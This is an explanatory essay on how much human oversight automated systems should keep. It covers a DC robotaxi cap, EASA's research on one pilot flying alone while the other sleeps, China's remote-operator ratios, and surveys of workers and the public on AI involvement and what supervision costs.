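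A bill in Washington, DC, addresses the three claims separately. It would allow driverless taxis by 2028 but cap them at 800 across all companies, and would give rideshare drivers and the companies' maintenance workers the right to organise, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026). It also includes protections for people hurt in a crash. A cap slows the loss of driving work without paying people to watch cars that may not need watching. However, it limits the benefits if the cars prove safer than human drivers, and the right to organise does little for drivers who no longer get any rides.

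Legislators can pursue accountability for remote staff, too, without putting anyone in the vehicle. Senator Markey's office (2026) has announced legislation on remote staff's qualifications and on reporting.

### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Large airliners fly with two pilots. Manufacturers have asked the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long flights would need fewer pilots. They argue that today's automation, combined with further cockpit systems and new procedures, can keep flights as safe as they are now. Airliners could later fly with only one pilot on board.

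In a study for EASA, Dutch and German aerospace researchers used earlier research, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments to compare a normal crew with the arrangement in which one pilot sleeps while the other flies. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) lists several things that a lone pilot loses.

The most important of these is the cross-check, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and nobody corrected the choice until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed it together. Software can check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.

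Help from the sleeping pilot may also come too late. People can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask. The lone pilot could also fall ill. In a simulation study, a fellow pilot noticed the illness after 90 seconds on average, and Rutten and colleagues judged that existing sensors could not detect it as reliably. Toilet breaks are also a problem, since a solo period would last 120 to 150 minutes and healthy pilots average a little over two hours between breaks.

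EASA concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" with current cockpits, though they did not prove the arrangement unsafe. Manufacturers had not supplied details of some of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. At least one experiment also had few participants. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. The agency had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

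Pilots' unions welcomed the result. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association considers the idea stalled for now. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further and doubts that anyone could "ever" reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. The study does not support IFALPA's claim, because it used the present cockpit as its reference. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the pilots' side also warned against compromising safety for "commercial convenience."

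Both sides have money at stake, but that doesn't change how long a person takes to wake up. The commercial case may also be weaker than it looks. Rutten and colleagues found that if the legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same, most categories of airline costs would not change, while extra automation, procedures and training would add to the total.

Accountability is hardly at issue in this dispute, because a pilot would remain in command either way. Unlike Boston's robotaxi proposal, EASA's standard also gives manufacturers a test to meet: they must show that one awake pilot with better equipment is as safe as two. If they can, the safety argument for the second pilot ends, and unions that still want two would have to argue openly for the jobs.

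### China's ratio of one person to three cars

A government can also limit how many cars each remote supervisor covers. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, according to The AV Market Strategist, an industry newsletter quoted by Human Progress. The newsletter attributes the ratio to concerns about traffic safety and about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. It cites no regulation or official statement, so it doesn't establish which motive mattered more or whether the ratio applied in every city.

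The ratio would have been a poor way to save jobs directly. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 remote operators on duty, but the same cars would need 3,000 drivers as ordinary taxis. The ratio could still have protected taxi drivers indirectly, by making robotaxis more expensive and slowing their spread.

Regulators have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors in early 2025 that it had reached one operator for every 20 cars and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year. At one operator for 20 cars, the fleet of 3,000 would need 150 people on duty, while Waymo reports roughly 70 for a fleet of that size. Part of this difference may reflect what the staff do, since a safety operator who watches cars has more work than an assistant who responds to requests for help. But the early limit of three was a political choice, not a measurement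 of how many cars a person can supervise.

### What workers and the public prefer

People who speak at hearings choose to attend, so they may not represent anyone else. In October 2026, rideshare drivers told Cambridge's city council that AI should help them rather than replace them, while the city's disability coordinator called driverless cars "a key to independence" for many disabled people (Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026)). Surveys can show how common such views are, but their results depend heavily on the question.

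The most detailed survey of workers, Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,500 US workers and 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over tasks from their own jobs. They also rated how much human involvement they preferred on a five-level scale, from the agent working alone to the task depending on a person throughout.

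Workers favoured automation for 46% of the tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent. On nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

These answers support deciding task by task what to hand over to AI, since the same worker may want to give up the scheduling and keep the client meetings. They are weaker evidence about supervision. A supervisor approves or stops work rather than sharing it, and someone who wants an equal partnership may not want to spend the day approving requests. The ratings also don't separate workers' motives for keeping a task, which may be that AI does it badly, that they enjoy it or that they need the income. The survey covered work done on computers, so it offers no guidance on trucks or aircraft.

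Answers to public surveys depend on which step of a decision the question describes. When Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults about AI in hiring in December 2022, 71% opposed letting it make the final decision, but only 41% opposed letting it review applications. An employer could satisfy most of these people by having a manager choose from a shortlist, even if software had already rejected 95% of the applicants. The survey is four years old, and few respondents can have used an AI agent at the time.

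General unease about AI does not show which decisions people want humans to keep making. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast. Someone who thinks so might want a person in every robotaxi, or only want companies to release new models less often.

### What managers expect, and what people would pay

Employers' intentions are harder to establish. The TechRadar column *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* reports that 57% of IT leaders think their systems will run without a human in the loop within a year. An executive at Extreme Networks, which sells network technology, wrote the column. It attributes the figure only to "recent research" and does not identify the survey, describe the sample or give the wording of the question.

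Even if the figure is accurate, the 57% may have had different plans in mind. Some may have meant what the column recommends, which is that people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" by reviewing outcomes instead of approving each action. Others may have meant no supervision at all. Managers also often miss their own deadlines, so their expectations for next year are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

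Preferences may change once people use a system. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent, for example, approve everything automatically more often than new users do, which a survey of new users would have missed. Experience can also make people more wary of autonomy, as when a stalled robotaxi holds up an ambulance.

Survey questions rarely include the cost of supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor costs a robotaxi company $20 an hour and each car gives two rides an hour. A monitor in every car adds $10 to each ride. One remote supervisor for three cars adds about $3.30, and one for 43 cars adds about 23 cents. A passenger could sincerely support "human oversight" in a survey and still choose the cheaper car. Similarly, people who want a human to review their loan application may change their minds if the review takes a week.

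A pollster could test this by asking half of a sample whether every robotaxi should carry a monitor, and asking the other half the same question with the extra $10 included. If support was 70% without the price and 30% with it, most of the apparent demand for a monitor would depend on leaving out the price. If support stayed high, that would be much better evidence that people value having someone in the car, but it wouldn't show whether they wanted a safer ride, someone to blame or a job for the driver.
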